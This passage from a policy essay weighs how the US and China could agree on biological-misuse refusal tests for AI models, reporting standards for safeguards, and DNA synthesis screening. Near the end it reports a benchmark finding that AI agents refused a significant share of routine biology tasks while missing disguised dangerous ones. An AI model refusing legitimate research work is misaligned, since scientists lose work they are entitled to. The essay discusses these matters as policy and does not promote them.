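Once a Chinese developer publishes a model, an American evaluator can download the files, run them on private servers and count the refusals without permission from anyone in Beijing. CAISI and SecureBio have both done this with several Chinese models. Loke and Casper consider this access a rare advantage when the two countries trust each other so little. Chinese evaluators can do the same with gpt-oss or any other American open model.

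Closed models are harder to check. An outsider has to send requests through the company's service, and the company can change the model or its filters at any time, as GPT-5.5's falling refusal rate showed. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a Chinese institute couldn't become an ordinary customer. Sending hundreds of dangerous biology prompts would also look like the misuse that Anthropic bans people for. If the company exempted the institute's account from bans, it would know which requests came from the testers and could treat them more strictly than everyone else's.

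American evaluators have better access to models. SecureBio asks companies for model versions close to what customers will get, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI reached agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Companies may give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This access depends on the companies' consent, which they are unlikely to give to a Chinese government laboratory.

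Washington could therefore check Beijing's side of a common minimum much more easily than Beijing could check Washington's, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably object. American testers could partly address this objection by publishing results for closed models on a fixed schedule, broken down in the same way as the results for open ones. China would still have to trust the American testers, but they would risk being caught if they published false results, because independent researchers in Europe and elsewhere can buy access to the same models.

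A refusal test doesn't need to be very large. Suppose the agreed minimum is 70 percent and a tester uses n prompts. If the model's true refusal rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate, a measure of random variation, is roughly

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

If a model refuses 70 percent of prompts, a 400-prompt test has a standard error of about 0.023, so the measured refusal rate will usually fall within 4.5 percentage points of the true one. With 100 prompts, the margin is about 9 points. A test of about 400 prompts, close to the size of BioTIER's dangerous set, could reliably distinguish a model that refuses 60 percent from one that refuses 70 percent. These margins are approximate because prompts on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together.

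Agreeing on the prompts is harder. If the two governments shared a set, each would show the other what its experts consider most dangerous, and developers might train their models on the prompts. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* describes a similar problem with publishing test results, which could draw attention to ways of misusing AI.

Each country could instead write its own prompts and keep them secret. Separately written tests can rank models similarly, as CAISI's and SecureBio's did, but they may differ in difficulty, so a score of 70 percent on one might correspond to 60 on the other. To compare the tests, both countries could run identical copies of open models. If gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2 each scored 10 points higher on the Chinese test than on the American one, the two sides would know that the Chinese test was easier to pass, at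 least around those scores, and could adjust the minimum score.

None of this helps with a rule on publication, because testing whether a model is too dangerous to publish has to happen while the developer still holds the only copy. At that stage, a model intended for open release is as hard for foreigners to examine as a closed one. The most realistic arrangement is for each country's own institute to test its developers' models before release and tell the other country the result in broad terms. Outsiders could check the result after publication, so the institute would at least risk its reputation if it lied.

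### A common standard for safeguards

A common test is useful only if everyone reports its results in the same way. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report GovAI published in June 2026, makes seven recommendations under four principles. It starts from the premise that there is no agreed way to judge whether a company's biological safeguards work or how they compare with another company's. The last column of the table applies the principles to an open-weight model.

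| Principle | What the developer would do | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable results | Use shared benchmarks, report results by type of biological risk, and include refusals of harmless prompts and how easily people get past the safeguards | Anyone can repeat the test |
| Attention to how people reach the model | Report separately on each major way of offering the model | Downloaded copies, the developer's own service and other hosts need separate results |
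| Safeguards that change | Say how protections will tighten as the model's uplift grows, and reassess them after new findings | The developer can change only its service and its next model |
| Room for legitimate science | Offer vetted researchers wider access, with more oversight | The developer can't vet people who download the weights |

The second principle, reporting results for hosted services and downloaded models separately, would fix the uneven comparison between filtered American services and unfiltered Chinese downloads. It would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the services around them. It would also show Chinese developers where they could improve quickly, since adding a filter to a hosted service is easier than retraining a model.

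The last two principles suit closed models better. A standard that rewarded only adjustable safeguards and vetted access would rate nearly every open model as inadequate, regardless of its capabilities, and Chinese negotiators might see it as a standard for American products. An agreement could avoid this by requiring stronger safeguards only when a model could give significant uplift, so a weak open model could pass with modest protections.

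The GovAI report also proposes combining the results into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a model's protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker. This is a sensible way to assess open-weight models, because refusal training in a downloaded model may be adequate against a curious amateur but ineffective against a group with a programmer, and a single pass mark would hide the difference. However, most current tests examine the model itself and provide little information about identity checks or monitoring, and the report offers only a preliminary framework for judging those.

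*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), an earlier proposal, sets out what companies should disclose about chemical and biological tests of their models. It drew on consultations with 23 experts. It deals with openness about the tests more than with what counts as a good result, so it would complement a minimum refusal rate.

Chinese and American evaluators also have a forum for working out the details. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a group that NTI and Concordia AI convene, with technical advice from SecureBio. Its members come from organisations in China, the EU, the UK and the US that test AI models' biological abilities. They plan a shared research agenda and a common template for reporting results. In one exercise, each member will decide how to respond to the same test finding. If they disagree, they will work out whether they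 read the evidence differently or have different thresholds for acting.

That exercise could keep the two governments from accusing each other of cheating over a difference in testing method. A model's score can change because a tester set its reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max", and companies don't always report the setting.

The group won't test or certify particular models. Its members may discuss only public information and may not share exact prompts or ways around safeguards. It keeps its membership list private, so outsiders can't tell which Chinese organisations take part or how close they are to the government. The group can prepare the technical side of an agreement, but somebody else would have to adopt and apply the rules.

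### Screening DNA orders

Some people would focus the diplomatic effort on synthesis screening instead. Companies that make DNA and RNA to order can compare each request with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. ChinaTalk argues that this belongs in the US–China talks because it doesn't depend on controlling AI models. Even someone who downloaded a model years ago and removed its refusals would still have to get an order past a supplier.

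According to ChinaTalk, China has about 34 percent of the world's synthesis providers, and firms with roughly 80 percent of global capacity already screen voluntarily. The first figure counts providers and the second measures capacity, so they can't be used to work out how much of the unscreened capacity is in China. Two large companies with Chinese roots, BGI and GenScript, have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders and customers.

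As of mid-2026, neither country required all its DNA synthesis providers to screen orders. The Trump administration dropped the previous US framework in 2025 and promised a stronger replacement. A bipartisan Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening mandatory, and in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting such a rule. China's Biosecurity Law requires government departments to monitor materials that could be used for bioterrorism, which could plausibly support a screening requirement, according to ChinaTalk.

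Both governments have domestic reasons to screen DNA orders, so screening suits demonstrated cooperation. A short check would also hardly slow a biotechnology company, since ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that every £1 the UK spent on screening would avert £3.50 of losses.

Screening is also a weakest-link problem. If suppliers with 80 percent of capacity screen carefully, an attacker needs only one supplier among the rest. Raising that share to 95 percent would help less than it appears to if the remaining suppliers are easy to find. The usual measures of progress can also mislead. Suppose a country has 100 suppliers, and the five largest fill 80 percent of orders and screen them all, while the others screen none. The country scores 80 percent by share of orders but 5 percent by share of suppliers.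 According to ChinaTalk, the share of orders is probably more accurate but harder to collect, because companies dislike disclosing such data. Neither figure measures how easily an attacker could find one of the 95 suppliers that don't screen.

Order screening is also harder for one country to check than a refusal rule. An American researcher can test GLM-5.2 at home but can't inspect a Chinese supplier's order records. ChinaTalk suggests that the two governments report aggregate numbers, such as how many orders their suppliers screen or refer for human review, and that neutral organisations in Switzerland help develop standards. It warns against moving the issue into the Biological Weapons Convention, where old disputes about inspection and cheating could stall it.

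The two measures mostly add up. Suppose refusals stop a share r of misuse attempts, and screening stops a share s of those that get through. The combined share stopped is then

1 − (1 − r)(1 − s).

The next table takes the values of r from the earlier worked example. The values of s are illustrative.

| | No effective screening | Screening stops a fifth of the rest | Screening stops half of the rest |
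|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models refuse 33 percent | 45 percent | 56 percent | 72.5 percent |
| Chinese models refuse 70 percent | 75 percent | 80 percent | 87.5 percent |

Good screening halves the gain from stricter Chinese refusals, from 30 points to 15. The lower figure for screening may be closer to the truth, since people who get past refusals are probably more persistent and better at finding a careless supplier. The calculation also assumes that every attempt needs synthetic DNA, but the Rajneeshee poisonings didn't. Refusals cover more kinds of attack, while screening is harder to get around once nearly every supplier does it.

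If negotiators had time for only one measure, screening would be the better choice, because it works on people who already have an unrestricted model. But they could probably pursue both. NTI and CACDA list AI guardrails and mandatory screening together in their statement, and different companies and officials would carry them out. The two would compete mainly for a place on the agenda of a short meeting between senior officials.

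### Doubts in both countries

Chinese developers have reason to fear that a safety test would become a trade weapon. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and China called the accusation groundless. Bessent described Chinese models as "dangerous" the day after the Shenzhen summit, in the same week that the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips. If a poor refusal score could get a model banned from the American market, Chinese companies would have reason to dispute the test even if they agreed with its aim. Loke and Casper consider the temptation to "weaponize safety standards" a risk to any cooperation.

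An agreement could reduce that risk by applying the same test to American open models and publishing all the results together. The two governments could also promise not to restrict a model on biological grounds if it passed, which would give developers a commercial reason to meet the minimum. Washington could still exclude a model that passed over data security or copying.

Americans worry more that Beijing would sign a rule and ignore it. If the rule required open models to refuse dangerous biological requests, violations would be easier to detect than usual, because anyone could download the next Chinese release and test it. They would be harder to detect in closed Chinese services and in models the government keeps to itself. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation unlikely soon, because both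 countries see AI as central to their economic and military rivalry, but they considered modest steps possible.

Scientists in either country could lose from a badly designed minimum standard. *BioTIER* shows little loss of usefulness on single harmless questions, but *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that AI agents doing longer work refused a significant share of routine biology tasks and still missed many disguised dangerous ones. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it carry out tasks. Companies' filters stopped many requests before the agent had examined the biological data. When agents examined the data, they sometimes found a threat that the request's wording had hidden.

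A common test should therefore include both questions and ordinary research tasks, and developers' models should have to do well on both. *BioSecBench-Refusal* also recommends judging public chatbots by a different standard from platforms that serve verified life scientists. An agreement could use this distinction to set a strict minimum standard for public chatbots without imposing it on every laboratory.

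Developers in other countries could undo some of the benefit of an agreement by publishing capable models that refuse fewer requests. Zheng considers cooperation between the two countries necessary but far from sufficient, and wants them to take any bilateral understanding to the United Nations. That looks difficult because Trump has told the UN that the United States rejects any global mechanism to control AI, and in July China launched its own AI cooperation organisation with 29 members, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, one of the founders, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

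But a shared test could spread without a treaty. France's Mistral could adopt it without asking the US or Chinese government, and outsiders could download the model and check the results.
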